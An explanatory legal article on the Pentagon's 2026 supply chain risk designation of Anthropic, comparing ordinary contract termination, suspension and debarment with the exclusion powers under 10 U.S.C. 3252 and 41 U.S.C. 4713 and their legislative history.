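# The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic and the purpose of the statutes behind it

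## How the Pentagon ordinarily stops buying from a company

In March 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Congress wrote the laws behind the designation to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government computer systems, and it is an open question whether those laws apply to a dispute over contract terms.

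Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic in other ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly against the government, but wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." The alternatives also matter legally because 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), one of the two powers the Pentagon used, requires the secretary to first find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." In May 2026, the appeals judges hearing the case about the other power, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), asked both sides whether there was a less intrusive way to end the relationship, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

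### Contracts, subcontracts and the rulebooks

A company that signs a contract with the government is a prime contractor. A company that the prime contractor hires or buys from to carry out that contract is a subcontractor, and the government has no contract with it. Software often reaches an agency inside another firm's product. From March 2025, for example, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Ending a contract with Anthropic therefore would not by itself have removed Claude from Pentagon systems.

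Contracting officers are the officials with authority to sign and end contracts. They follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers most federal agencies, and the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds rules for the Pentagon.

The FAR and the DFARS are both being rewritten. Starting in May 2025, the FAR Council, which maintains the FAR, posted new model text on a government website without publishing it in the Federal Register. Agencies had 30 days to adopt each piece as a "class deviation," a standing departure from the printed rules, according to the National Law Review. Formal rulemaking followed. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's running account, lists proposed rules for 20 parts of the FAR on June 23, 2026 and for another 16 on September 18, with a last set due before the end of the year. The Pentagon is also moving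 the DFARS from class deviations to formal rules, according to Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors’ Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul*. The provisions described below on suspension, debarment and most terminations come from the model text, and their details may still change.

### The freedom to choose suppliers

The usual starting point is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), in which steel producers sued to stop Labor Secretary Frances Perkins from setting a minimum wage for companies that sold to the government. The Supreme Court held that the producers had no right to sue, and it did not decide whether Perkins had applied the wage law correctly. It reasoned that Congress had passed the law to guide the government's purchasing agents and had given sellers no rights to enforce. Like a private buyer, the government may "determine those with whom it will deal" and set its own terms.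 By that reasoning, the Pentagon may insist on a clause allowing all lawful uses and buy only from companies that accept it.

The government's freedom to choose its suppliers is narrower now than it was in 1940. Congress requires competition for most contracts, and losing bidders can challenge an award. The Constitution also limits an agency's reasons for dropping a supplier. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) concerned a Kansas trash hauler who had publicly criticized the county board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from losing a contract in retaliation for speech on public matters, even if the government could otherwise end the contract at will. Courts weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer.

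### Letting the contract run out

Many federal contracts have a short base period followed by options, which give only the government the right to extend the contract on terms already agreed. The government can decline an option without finding the company at fault or holding a hearing. To exercise one, Part 17 of the FAR has traditionally required the contracting officer to find, among other things, that the need still exists and that the option is the best way to meet it. When an agency declines an option, it still pays the company for the work it has already ordered. The company can sue for breach, but to win it would generally have to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion.

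The drawback is delay. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, dated from July 2025 and ran for two years, so simply waiting for it to expire would have meant waiting until mid-2027. (An agency need not spend up to such a ceiling in the meantime.)

### Termination for convenience

An agency that wants to stop buying sooner can use the termination for convenience clause, a standard term that lets the government end a contract early even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The only substantive test in Part 49 of the *FAR Overhaul* text is that termination be in the government's interest. The contracting officer sends a written notice stating the effective date and whether the termination covers all or part of the contract. The contractor has no right to a hearing first. It must stop the terminated work at once, end the related subcontracts, and submit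 a settlement proposal.

In a settlement, the government pays the contractor for completed work and for preparations made for the canceled work, with a reasonable profit on both. It does not pay consequential damages or the profit the contractor expected on work it never did. The total, excluding settlement costs, cannot exceed the contract price. If the contractor would have lost money on the full job, it gets no profit and the contracting officer scales the payment down. Subcontractors have no direct contract claim against the government and must seek payment from the company that hired them.

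Simpler rules apply to ordinary commercial software. When the government ends a fixed-price contract, the codified section *12.403 Termination* (2026) entitles the contractor to the percentage of the price that matches the percentage of work done before the notice, plus any charges it can show resulted directly from the termination. Ending the contract does not by itself give the government a right to audit the company's records.

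Settlement payments can take a while. The model text gives contractors a year to submit a final settlement proposal, and one of the June 2026 proposals would cut that to 90 days. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) notes that contractors would still have to supply the same information, including settled figures from their subcontractors. It warns that contractors could rush out proposals based on incomplete accounts and face False Claims Act liability if the figures are wrong. The deadline would not apply directly to commercial contracts, though contracting officers might use it for them too.

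If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the contracting officer sets it. The contractor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

Challenging the decision to terminate is much harder. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Court of Claims refused to let the Navy use the clause to excuse giving a contractor's work to a cheaper rival that the Navy had known about when it signed the contract. Later judges read that decision narrowly. Under *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996), a termination for convenience stands unless the contractor proves bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002) required clear and convincing evidence of bad faith. Contractors have usually had to show something close to a specific intent to injure them. A contractor who succeeds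 can treat the termination as a breach and claim lost profits.

An agency that ends a contract because it dislikes the supplier's terms has an ordinary business reason, and a bad faith claim on those facts alone looks nearly hopeless. The claim would be somewhat stronger if the agency was also angry at the supplier, but the agency could answer that it would have ended the contract anyway. The Pentagon's practical worry would have been the handover, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with that.

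### Termination for default

The government can terminate a contract for default, which the commercial rules call termination for cause, only if the contractor has failed to deliver on time, failed to perform some other term, or fallen so far behind that performance is at risk. The government does not have to warn the company before terminating for late delivery. For other failures, the contracting officer must specify the problem in writing and allow at least 10 days to fix it, and where practical should invite the company to explain why the contract should continue. The government does not hold a formal hearing before it decides.

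When the government terminates a fixed-price contract for default, it owes nothing for the contractor's costs on undelivered work and can recover advance payments for that work. It can also buy the same thing elsewhere and charge the contractor any extra cost. The agency reports the termination to a federal performance database, which other contracting officers must consult before making larger awards, so the report can hurt the contractor more than losing the contract.

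Because the consequences are heavy, the contractor can appeal the default finding itself to the same boards and court. If it proves that it was not in default, or that the failure was beyond its control and not its fault, the termination is treated as one for convenience and the government pays on that basis. An agency therefore gains little by alleging default to drop a supplier that has performed.

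### Suspension and debarment

The measures described so far end one contract and leave the company free to compete for others. Suspension and debarment apply to the company itself and generally bar it from new contracts. Both are based on the rule that agencies may award contracts only to "responsible" firms, meaning those with the means, record and integrity to perform. Under Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, agencies may impose either measure only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment."

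The listed causes for debarment are mostly misconduct, such as fraud, bribery, bid-rigging, tax delinquency, willful failure to perform, or a history of bad performance. An agency can also debar a contractor for any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects the contractor's present responsibility. Without a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must establish the cause by a preponderance of the evidence. Even when it does, debarment is optional, and the official should consider mitigating and aggravating factors, such as whether the company investigated the problem itself and disciplined those involved.

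To debar a company, the agency first sends it a notice of proposed debarment that states the reasons and the cause relied on. The company has 30 days to respond. If its response raises a genuine dispute over material facts, and no court has already settled them, the agency must let the company appear with counsel, present witnesses and confront any person the agency presents. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. It covers every division of the company unless the decision is narrower. It also applies across all executive agencies, but an agency's head can keep dealing with the company by stating compelling reasons in writing.

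Suspension is an emergency measure that requires only "adequate evidence," which an indictment satisfies, and a need for immediate action. The company can respond only after the suspension has begun. Unless legal proceedings start, a suspension must end after 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for more time.

Suspension and debarment both guarantee a company a statement of the cause, a right to reply within 30 days and a decision on a record that includes the reply. A company that loses can then sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. A suspended company can reply only after the suspension takes effect, and a notice of *proposed* debarment bars a company from new awards while it prepares its reply. The district court's remark that Section 3252 lacks the procedures that normally come before a suspension or debarment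 is therefore fair as to debarment, but slightly overstates the protection.

Neither measure requires anyone to terminate existing contracts. Agencies may let them continue unless the agency head directs otherwise, but may not add new work or exercise options without compelling reasons. The company is not entitled to compensation for the business it loses.

Under 48 C.F.R. § 9.405-2, a listed company can still get some subcontracts. If a subcontract with a listed company needs the government's consent, the agency must refuse it unless the agency head sets out compelling reasons. For other new subcontracts above $45,000, a prime contractor needs a compelling reason to use a listed company and must explain it in writing to the contracting officer beforehand. Subcontracts for commercially available off-the-shelf items are exempt. These are goods sold in quantity to the public and supplied to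 the government unmodified, including a lot of software.

### Debarment without the procedure

Courts do not allow an agency to quietly refuse a company every contract without formally debarring it, a practice they call de facto debarment. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that although no one has a right to a government contract, an agency may not bar a business from competing without fair procedures. The court applied the same principle in *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), which involved a milk supplier for American bases overseas. Contracting officers had rejected the company for lack of integrity, relying on an audit report it had no chance to answer. The court held that due process entitled the company to notice of the charges and an opportunity to respond.

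Losing one contract, or even several, does not meet the doctrine's high threshold. In *Trifax v. District of Columbia* (2003), the same court rejected the claim of a nursing contractor that had lost some city work after a critical report but kept winning other government business. The Court of Federal Claims said in *TLT Construction v. United States* (2001) that a company can prove the claim by showing that the agency stated it would award the company nothing in future, or acted in a way that amounted to the same thing. Under *Perkins*, an agency is free to choose another supplier each time, but if it announces a permanent ban, it owes the company a hearing.

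| | Trigger | Notice and hearing | Who is bound | Duration | Payment | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an option | Agency's choice | No hearing | Parties to one contract | Company may bid again at once | Work already ordered | Breach claim, with proof of bad faith or abuse of discretion |
| Termination for convenience | Government's interest | Written notice, no hearing | Parties to one contract, and subcontractors on the terminated work | Company may bid again at once | Work done and preparations, with profit; none for unperformed work | Contract appeals board or Court of Federal Claims |
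| Termination for default | Failure to perform, or performance at risk | Usually 10 days to cure; none for late delivery | As for convenience | Company may bid again, with a mark on its record | Accepted deliveries; contractor may owe repurchase costs | Same forums; a win converts it to convenience |
| Suspension | Adequate evidence of a listed or similarly serious cause, and urgency | Immediate notice; 30 days to respond afterwards | All executive agencies; many new subcontracts | 12 to 18 months, longer if legal proceedings begin | Existing contracts may continue | Response to the agency, then district court |
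| Debarment | Conviction, civil judgment, or other serious cause on a preponderance of evidence | Notice of proposal; 30 days to respond; hearing on disputed facts | All executive agencies; many new subcontracts | Generally up to three years | Existing contracts may continue | Response to the agency, then district court |

### An example: a licence the agency dislikes

Suppose an agency pays $6 million a year for a data analysis program, under a fixed-price commercial contract with a one-year base period and one option year. The licence forbids a lawful use that the agency now wants. The vendor has delivered on time and has not broken any terms of the contract. A second company, an integrator, has built the program into a system it runs for the agency under a separate prime contract.

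If the agency declines the option, its own subscription ends after twelve months at no extra cost. If it terminates for convenience after nine months, it owes about $4.5 million, three quarters of the year's price, plus any charges the vendor can show resulted from the termination. Either way, its next solicitation can require vendors to allow the disputed use, and the vendor can accept that term or lose the business. This solves most of the problem for a buyer whose complaint is about the licence.

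The copy inside the integrator's system stays in place. To remove it, the agency has to go through the integrator. It can negotiate a contract change and pay for a replacement, or it can terminate the part of the work that depends on the program, in which case the integrator must end the matching subcontract. If forty systems contained the program, the agency would have to identify them and then repeat this process for each one.

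A default termination would fail because the vendor has performed. Debarment has no obvious legal basis either. The listed causes do not include refusing to sell on the buyer's terms, and the catch-all covers conduct that casts doubt on a company's fitness to hold contracts, which hard bargaining does not. Even if the agency debarred the vendor and the decision survived in court, the integrator could keep its existing subcontract unless the agency head intervened. It could also sign new subcontracts if the program counts as off-the-shelf. A version tailored for the government probably would not qualify, so debarment would restrict the integrator more in that case. The debarment rules would not stop the integrator from using the program in work unrelated to the government.

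These tools look much weaker if a foreign intelligence service has penetrated the vendor and could plant hidden code in its updates. The agency may know this only from secret sources, but a debarment notice must give reasons the vendor can answer. The off-the-shelf exemption could also leave the dangerous component in every integrator's product. Between 2010 and 2018, Congress created two powers to exclude suppliers who pose that kind of risk.

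## 2010 to 2018: Congress creates two powers to exclude risky suppliers

### The threat in 2010

Section 3252 goes back to December 2009, when the defense secretary sent Congress a report on trusted defense systems. The secretary had found that the globalization of the information technology industry made Pentagon systems and networks more vulnerable to attack. The Senate Committee on Armed Services' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2011* (2010), a report on that year's defense bill, describes the danger as "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers." Congress addressed the related problem of counterfeit electronic parts in the following year's defense act.

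The committee proposed letting the secretary set qualification requirements for suppliers, count supply chain risk as a significant factor when comparing bids, and exclude a particular source where necessary to avoid an unacceptable risk. The proposal covered only sensitive systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. The Pentagon recommended the definition of "supply chain risk," and Congress has barely changed it since.

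The passage takes up less than a page. It names no country or company and does not specify whether the "adversary" in the definition has to be foreign. It is good evidence that Congress had attacks on computer systems in mind, but weak evidence for most other claims about what Congress intended.

### From Section 806 to Section 3252

House and Senate negotiators settled the final text before anyone introduced it as a bill, so it has no conference report, the document that usually explains a compromise between the two chambers. Congress published a committee print in its place. The president signed the bill on January 7, 2011, with the new power in Section 806. Arnold & Porter's *Congress Expands Department of Defense Authority to Exclude Companies* (2011), a law firm's advisory from that month, described the power as a response to the risk that a company in the supply chain "could sabotage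 the operation of the system."

The Pentagon described the threat in similar terms in Instruction 5200.44, its November 2012 internal policy on protecting mission-critical functions. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, the instruction refers to sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The instruction deserves some weight as an early reading of the law by an agency that helped write it. "Other hostile elements" could include Americans, though the phrase follows "foreign intelligence" and "terrorists" in the list.

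The Pentagon did not publish contracting rules for Section 806 until November 2013. The power was temporary, but Congress extended it to September 2018 and required a report on its effectiveness by January 2017, according to *Extension of authority relating to management of supply-chain risk*, a page on the federal contracting website Wifcon. In November 2018 the Congressional Budget Office still could not determine whether the Pentagon had ever used the power.

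Congress made the power permanent in August 2018 as 10 U.S.C. § 2339a. It has been Section 3252 since January 2022, when a reorganization of defense procurement law renumbered it.

### A broader law for all agencies

Section 806 did not cover civilian agencies or the Pentagon's routine office systems. Senators Claire McCaskill and James Lankford introduced the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in June 2018 to fill those gaps. Congress passed it that December as part of the *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act* (2018).

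The main explanation of the law's purpose is *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018), a report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It warns of "hostile nation states and other bad actors" seeking access to sensitive information through the technology the government buys. Its case studies are Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and it quotes the FBI director's concern about companies "beholden to foreign governments." Agencies had reacted to these companies piecemeal, and the committee wanted a common framework.

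Every company the committee discussed was foreign, but the text it approved was not limited to foreign entities. The definition in the bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018), already referred to a risk from "any person."

The safeguards changed much more. The June version did not require agencies to notify the supplier. An agency could block bid protests, which are losing bidders' challenges to contract awards, by withholding its reasons. It could act to protect "the public interest" as well as national security. The version the committee reported dropped the public interest ground, gave suppliers 30 days to respond, and created a right to sue in the D.C. Circuit.

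The enacted version also dropped the agency's general power to withhold its reasons and barred agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership." The rule does not address how agencies should treat American companies.

### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The two definitions share a structure and many words. The table breaks them into parts, using the current text of Section 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) and Section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) of the U.S. Code.

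| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design and manufacturing to operation and maintenance | The same stages, plus disposition and retirement |
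| To what | A national security system | A covered article |
| With what harm | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

Section 3252 does not define "adversary." The word can mean any opponent, including the other side in a lawsuit, but in writing about defense it usually means an enemy. Congress has used the narrower phrase "foreign adversary" in other laws, which suggests that an adversary under Section 3252 could be American. But bargaining hard does not necessarily make a company an adversary. Section 4713 avoids this ambiguity by using "any person," which covers American companies, criminals and disgruntled employees.

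Both definitions cover the risk of tampering by someone other than the supplier. If a foreign intelligence service had broken into the servers on which an honest American company builds its software, the defense secretary could exclude the company under Section 3252, because an adversary might act through it. But if the secretary's theory is that the company itself would do the tampering, the company has to be the adversary.

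Both lists begin with sabotage and "maliciously" adding a function the buyer does not want, such as a hidden way into the system. These acts are deliberate, so an honest programming error is neither. One list ends with the catch-all "otherwise subvert" and the other with "otherwise manipulate." Courts often read a catch-all in light of the specific words before it, which would limit both phrases to conduct resembling sabotage. "Manipulate" is still the more neutral word, since a vendor that openly changes how its product works could be said to manipulate it, while "subvert" implies undermining the system.

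Only Section 4713 includes the phrase "extract data," which covers a supplier that secretly copies an agency's files even if its product works properly. Section 3252 also covers spying, but only if an adversary subverts a national security system in order to "surveil" it.

The act must also have a listed harm as its purpose or merely as its result, depending on how the phrase "so as to" is read. The difference matters when someone interferes with a system for reasons they consider good. On either reading, harm alone is not enough. For example, a vendor that goes bankrupt and switches off its servers denies the agency the use of its product without sabotaging it.

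Neither definition sets a minimum probability. Both refer to a risk that someone "may" act, so the agency can exclude a supplier before anything has happened. Section 4713 partly makes up for this by requiring the recommending officials to find a "significant" risk. Section 3252 had the same requirement until December 2024.

The type of system can also determine whether a power applies. National security systems are those used for intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, command of military forces, or other functions critical to military or intelligence missions, as well as those that are part of a weapon. The term also covers systems that handle classified information, but generally not routine business systems such as payroll. Covered articles include nearly all information technology, such as cloud services, telecommunications equipment, and other products with embedded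 technology.

Both definitions cover the risk that a foreign agent might plant code in missile software. Only Section 4713 covers the risk that a payroll vendor's employee might copy personnel records and sell them. Neither covers a payroll program that crashes every month because its maker is careless, and the agency should use its ordinary contract remedies in that case. A licence that forbids certain uses does not by itself bring a supplier under either definition. The government would have to show a risk that the supplier, or somebody else, would interfere with the product.

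Courts said little about these powers before 2026. In an April 2026 order in Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit listed what counts as a supply chain risk under Section 4713 among "novel and difficult questions" (reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

### The steps under Section 3252

The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use this power only in a "covered procurement." To qualify, a procurement must be for a national security system or technology going into one, and its solicitation or contract must already address supply chain risk, so the Pentagon has to plan ahead. In its standard *Notice of supply chain risk*, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Pentagon warns bidders that it may consider public and non-public information about them and their supply chains, including "all-source intelligence."

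Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and make written findings. Among other things, the secretary must find that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, and also the intelligence committees if the system belongs to an intelligence program. The notice must summarize the risk assessment, discuss the less intrusive measures considered, and explain why they were not reasonably available.

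Under the original procedure, a secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer to exclude a supplier, according to the interim rule in the Federal Register (2013). The recommendation had to be based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and the acquisition chief also had to agree to the written findings. Congress removed all of these requirements in December 2024, along with a limit on delegating the decision to lower officials.

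The Pentagon kept these checks in its own rules. The DFARS section titled *Determination and notification*, in a copy from August 2026, still requires the joint recommendation, the intelligence under secretary's assessment and the acquisition chief's agreement. Courts generally hold agencies to their own regulations until the agencies amend them, even if Congress has stopped requiring the same thing. The intelligence assessment is probably the most useful of these checks because the official who writes it has access to evidence about hostile actors and, unlike the acquisition chief, is not responsible for buying the product.

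Section 3252 does not require the government to notify the supplier before the decision. The district court presumed this was because "most hostile adversaries are foreign actors who lack due process rights." That may be right, but the need for secrecy explains it equally well, since a warning could reveal how the government learned of a plot. The June 2018 draft of FASCSA is also some reason for caution about the court's explanation, because it covered "any person," including Americans, and did not require notice either.

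The secretary can also limit disclosure of the reasons by making an additional written finding that the risk to national security from disclosing them outweighs the risk from withholding them. The Pentagon must then tell the affected parties no more than is necessary to carry out the exclusion.

### The steps under Section 4713

Any agency head, including the defense secretary, can use Section 4713. The agency head can delegate the decision only to officials no lower than one level below the deputy secretary. As with Section 3252, the purchase must be a covered procurement, usually one in which the agency has made supply chain risk part of its requirements, its evaluation or the contract.

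The process starts when the agency's acquisition chief and its chief information officer jointly recommend action because they see a significant supply chain risk. The two officers must review any risk assessment available through the government's central information-sharing agency. Section 4713 does not require a new assessment, but the U.S. Code's *Requirements for executive agencies* separately makes each agency head responsible for assessing supply chain risks.

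The agency then notifies the supplier. The notice must describe the procedure and, as far as security and law enforcement allow, the information behind the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to submit evidence and arguments. The agency must keep the notice confidential until it decides, which protects the reputation of a supplier that can rebut the recommendation.

After considering the response and consulting its chief information security officer, the agency makes its written findings. These findings include the same points about necessity and less intrusive measures as under Section 3252. The agency must also specify whether the decision covers a single procurement or a class of them. It then sends Congress the recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment reviewed, and its reasons. The notice goes to more recipients than under Section 3252, including the leaders of both parties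 in each chamber.

If an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head can temporarily postpone the notices to the supplier and to Congress, but only as far as that interest requires. Section 4713 does not define the phrase. It lists nothing else that can be postponed, so the joint recommendation and written findings apparently still have to come first. The agency has 60 days after its decision to carry out the exclusion, and it must inform Congress within seven days of doing so. As soon as practicable, it must also give the supplier the postponed notice, consider the supplier's response promptly, and change the decision if appropriate.

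In an ordinary case, a company that receives notice on June 2 has until July 2 to respond, and the agency must consider any response before excluding it. In an urgent case, the agency could exclude the company on the same day it decides to. The company would then be trying to reverse a decision that customers and competitors may already know about.

Each year, agencies must review their decisions and report to Congress on their use of the power. The power expires on December 31, 2033. Congress originally gave it five years and extended it in 2022.

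### Less intrusive measures

Neither law defines "less intrusive measures." For software, the obvious candidates are testing each version before installing it, cutting the product off from the vendor's servers, limiting it to less sensitive systems, and agreeing on stricter contract terms. Not renewing the contract might also qualify, since it removes the product without a formal finding against the company.

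A measure must be reasonably available and must reduce the supply chain risk. An agency that fears hidden code can fairly reject a contractual promise from the company it suspects of hiding it. It would find it harder to reject independent testing without giving a reason, because both laws require it to discuss the alternatives with Congress. But that discussion need not be public, and neither law requires the agency to try an alternative first.

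### What an exclusion can reach

Both laws authorize particular actions in particular procurements. Neither mentions "designating" a company, and a designation has legal effect only through those actions. Under both laws, the agency can exclude a supplier that fails a qualification requirement or scores badly on supply chain risk. It can also refuse consent to a subcontract with the supplier, or direct a prime contractor not to consider the supplier for one. Section 4713 adds the power to find that a supplier is not a "responsible source," which is also the concept behind debarment.

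Neither list includes canceling an existing contract with the supplier or removing software the agency has already installed. An agency that wants to do either needs other authority, such as the termination for convenience clause.

A Section 3252 exclusion covers only national security systems and the technology that goes into them. It does not bind civilian agencies, as the district court pointed out, and it does not require defense contractors to stop dealing with the excluded company in unrelated work. The Pentagon's rules also exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to its contract.

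Government lawyers conceded still more when they defended the designation of Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said a contractor could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. The Pentagon could forbid other uses only under a different power.

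Section 4713 covers more of an agency's own purchasing because it includes ordinary information technology. But it does not let one agency make decisions for another, and it has no provision on what contractors buy for their private business.

The broadest exclusions under Section 4713 can come close to debarment. If an agency defines the class of procurements to include almost everything it buys, an excluded technology company loses nearly all of that agency's business. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which industry groups filed in the Anthropic case, argued that the Pentagon had effectively debarred the company without the required process. Debarment is still broader, since it applies across all executive agencies.

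### Where a supplier can sue

Section 3252 does not create a special route to court, so a supplier can sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, as it could after a debarment. But if the secretary has limited disclosure, the section rules out review "in a bid protest" before the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, "or in any Federal court." This clearly blocks bid protests, but it is less clear whether it also blocks other lawsuits, such as a constitutional claim.

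Under FASCSA, a supplier challenges a Section 4713 exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit and cannot file a bid protest. It has 60 days to file after the agency notifies it of the exclusion. The court can set the exclusion aside if it is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or the required procedure, exceeds the agency's powers, or lacks substantial support in the administrative record. The government can show classified evidence to the judges alone, so a supplier may lose because of evidence it never sees.

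A supplier can challenge a "covered procurement action," which may not be the same as the written finding that precedes it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to review the finding. In its April order, the court said it would have to consider whether the company was challenging a reviewable action at that stage. If suppliers had to wait until they were excluded, a finding could drive away their customers for months before any court reviewed it.

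The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic. Because challenges under the two laws follow different routes, the company had to bring one case in a district court and another in the D.C. Circuit.

### FASCSA orders

A Section 4713 exclusion differs from a FASCSA order. Different officials issue them, and a FASCSA order can apply to the whole government. Commentators often confuse the two, which is understandable because Congress created both in the same act, the U.S. Code uses the same definition of supply chain risk for both, and challenges to both go to the D.C. Circuit.

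A FASCSA order begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council. An official from the White House budget office chairs the council, and its members include the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The council also develops common standards and helps agencies share information about risky suppliers. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to need about ten employees.

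The council can recommend an exclusion order, which keeps a supplier or product out of future procurements, or a removal order, which requires agencies to take a product out of their systems. It must notify the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. Where practicable, the council also describes steps the supplier could take to get the recommendation withdrawn.

Three officials can issue the order, and each official's order binds only part of the government. The homeland security secretary covers civilian agencies, the defense secretary covers the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. If all three issue the same order, it covers the whole government, and the General Services Administration helps remove the supplier from government-wide contracts.

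Under the June 2018 draft, one agency could exclude a supplier and the council could then extend the exclusion to every other agency. Congress instead created a separate procedure for government-wide orders. The council has no vote on a Section 4713 exclusion, and other agencies can still buy from the supplier unless they exclude it themselves or a FASCSA order applies to them.

### The powers compared with debarment

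| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" | The company's own misconduct or lack of responsibility |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same acts, plus data extraction and other manipulation | Fraud, serious nonperformance or a similarly serious cause |
| Who recommends | Congress requires only consultation; the DFARS requires the acquisition chief and chief information officer | Chief acquisition officer and chief information officer | No joint recommendation required |
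| Who assesses the risk | Under the DFARS, the under secretary for intelligence | Recommending officials review any available assessment | Debarring official weighs the evidence |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the scope of the exclusion | Cause for debarment, usually by a preponderance of the evidence |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | 30 days to respond | 30 days to respond, with a hearing on disputed facts |
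| Urgent route | No separate route | Agency can act first and notify the supplier afterwards | Suspension, with a response afterwards |
| Reports to Congress | Notice before the exclusion | Notice before the exclusion, or later if urgent; annual reports | None required |
| Systems or products | National security systems and their technology | Nearly all information technology | All goods and services |
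| Agencies bound | The Pentagon or one military department | The agency that acts | All executive agencies |
| Subcontractors | Subcontracts for national security systems | Subcontracts in covered procurements | Many new subcontracts, with an off-the-shelf exemption |
| Duration | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, but yearly review | Generally up to three years |
| Court | Federal district court; no bid protest if the secretary limits disclosure | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | Federal district court |

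## The companies excluded on security grounds before Anthropic

### How often agencies used the powers

The public record contains no exclusion under Section 3252 or Section 4713 before 2026. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*, written just after the defense secretary announced the designation, found no public record of the Pentagon designating any company under Section 3252. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, counted only one publicly reported use of Section 3252 or FASCSA, a 2025 order against the Swiss company Acronis. That order came through FASCSA's council, not Section 4713.

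There seems to be no public official count of how often the Pentagon has used Section 3252. The closest evidence is an audit of the Energy Department, which received a similar power in December 2013 to protect nuclear weapons and related systems. The definition of supply chain risk for that power is almost the same as Section 3252's and includes the word "adversary." The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) found that the department had never used the power.

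Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the weapons, told GAO why. Excluding one supplier could take six months or longer because the energy secretary had to approve it personally. The exclusion would then apply to only one procurement, so the supplier would keep its existing contracts and could compete for others. The officials had identified some software companies with ties to "foreign countries of concern" that might justify using the power, but they preferred other tools. In an earlier case, a government-wide directive had solved the problem first.

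The Pentagon had a similar power and probably had similar reasons for not using it. In 2026 it interpreted that power more broadly than the nuclear officials had interpreted theirs, applying one designation to all of its national security systems.

Some earlier uses may be secret. The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to keep its notices to the affected parties confidential if a secretary limits disclosure under Section 3252. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Securing the Homeland Security Supply Chain Act of 2018* (2018) mentions that the intelligence agencies have a comparable power. Their purchases are even less visible. Any secret cases were more likely exclusions from single procurements than broad bans on a company, because the Pentagon could hardly keep a broad ban secret from all the contractors that had to obey it.

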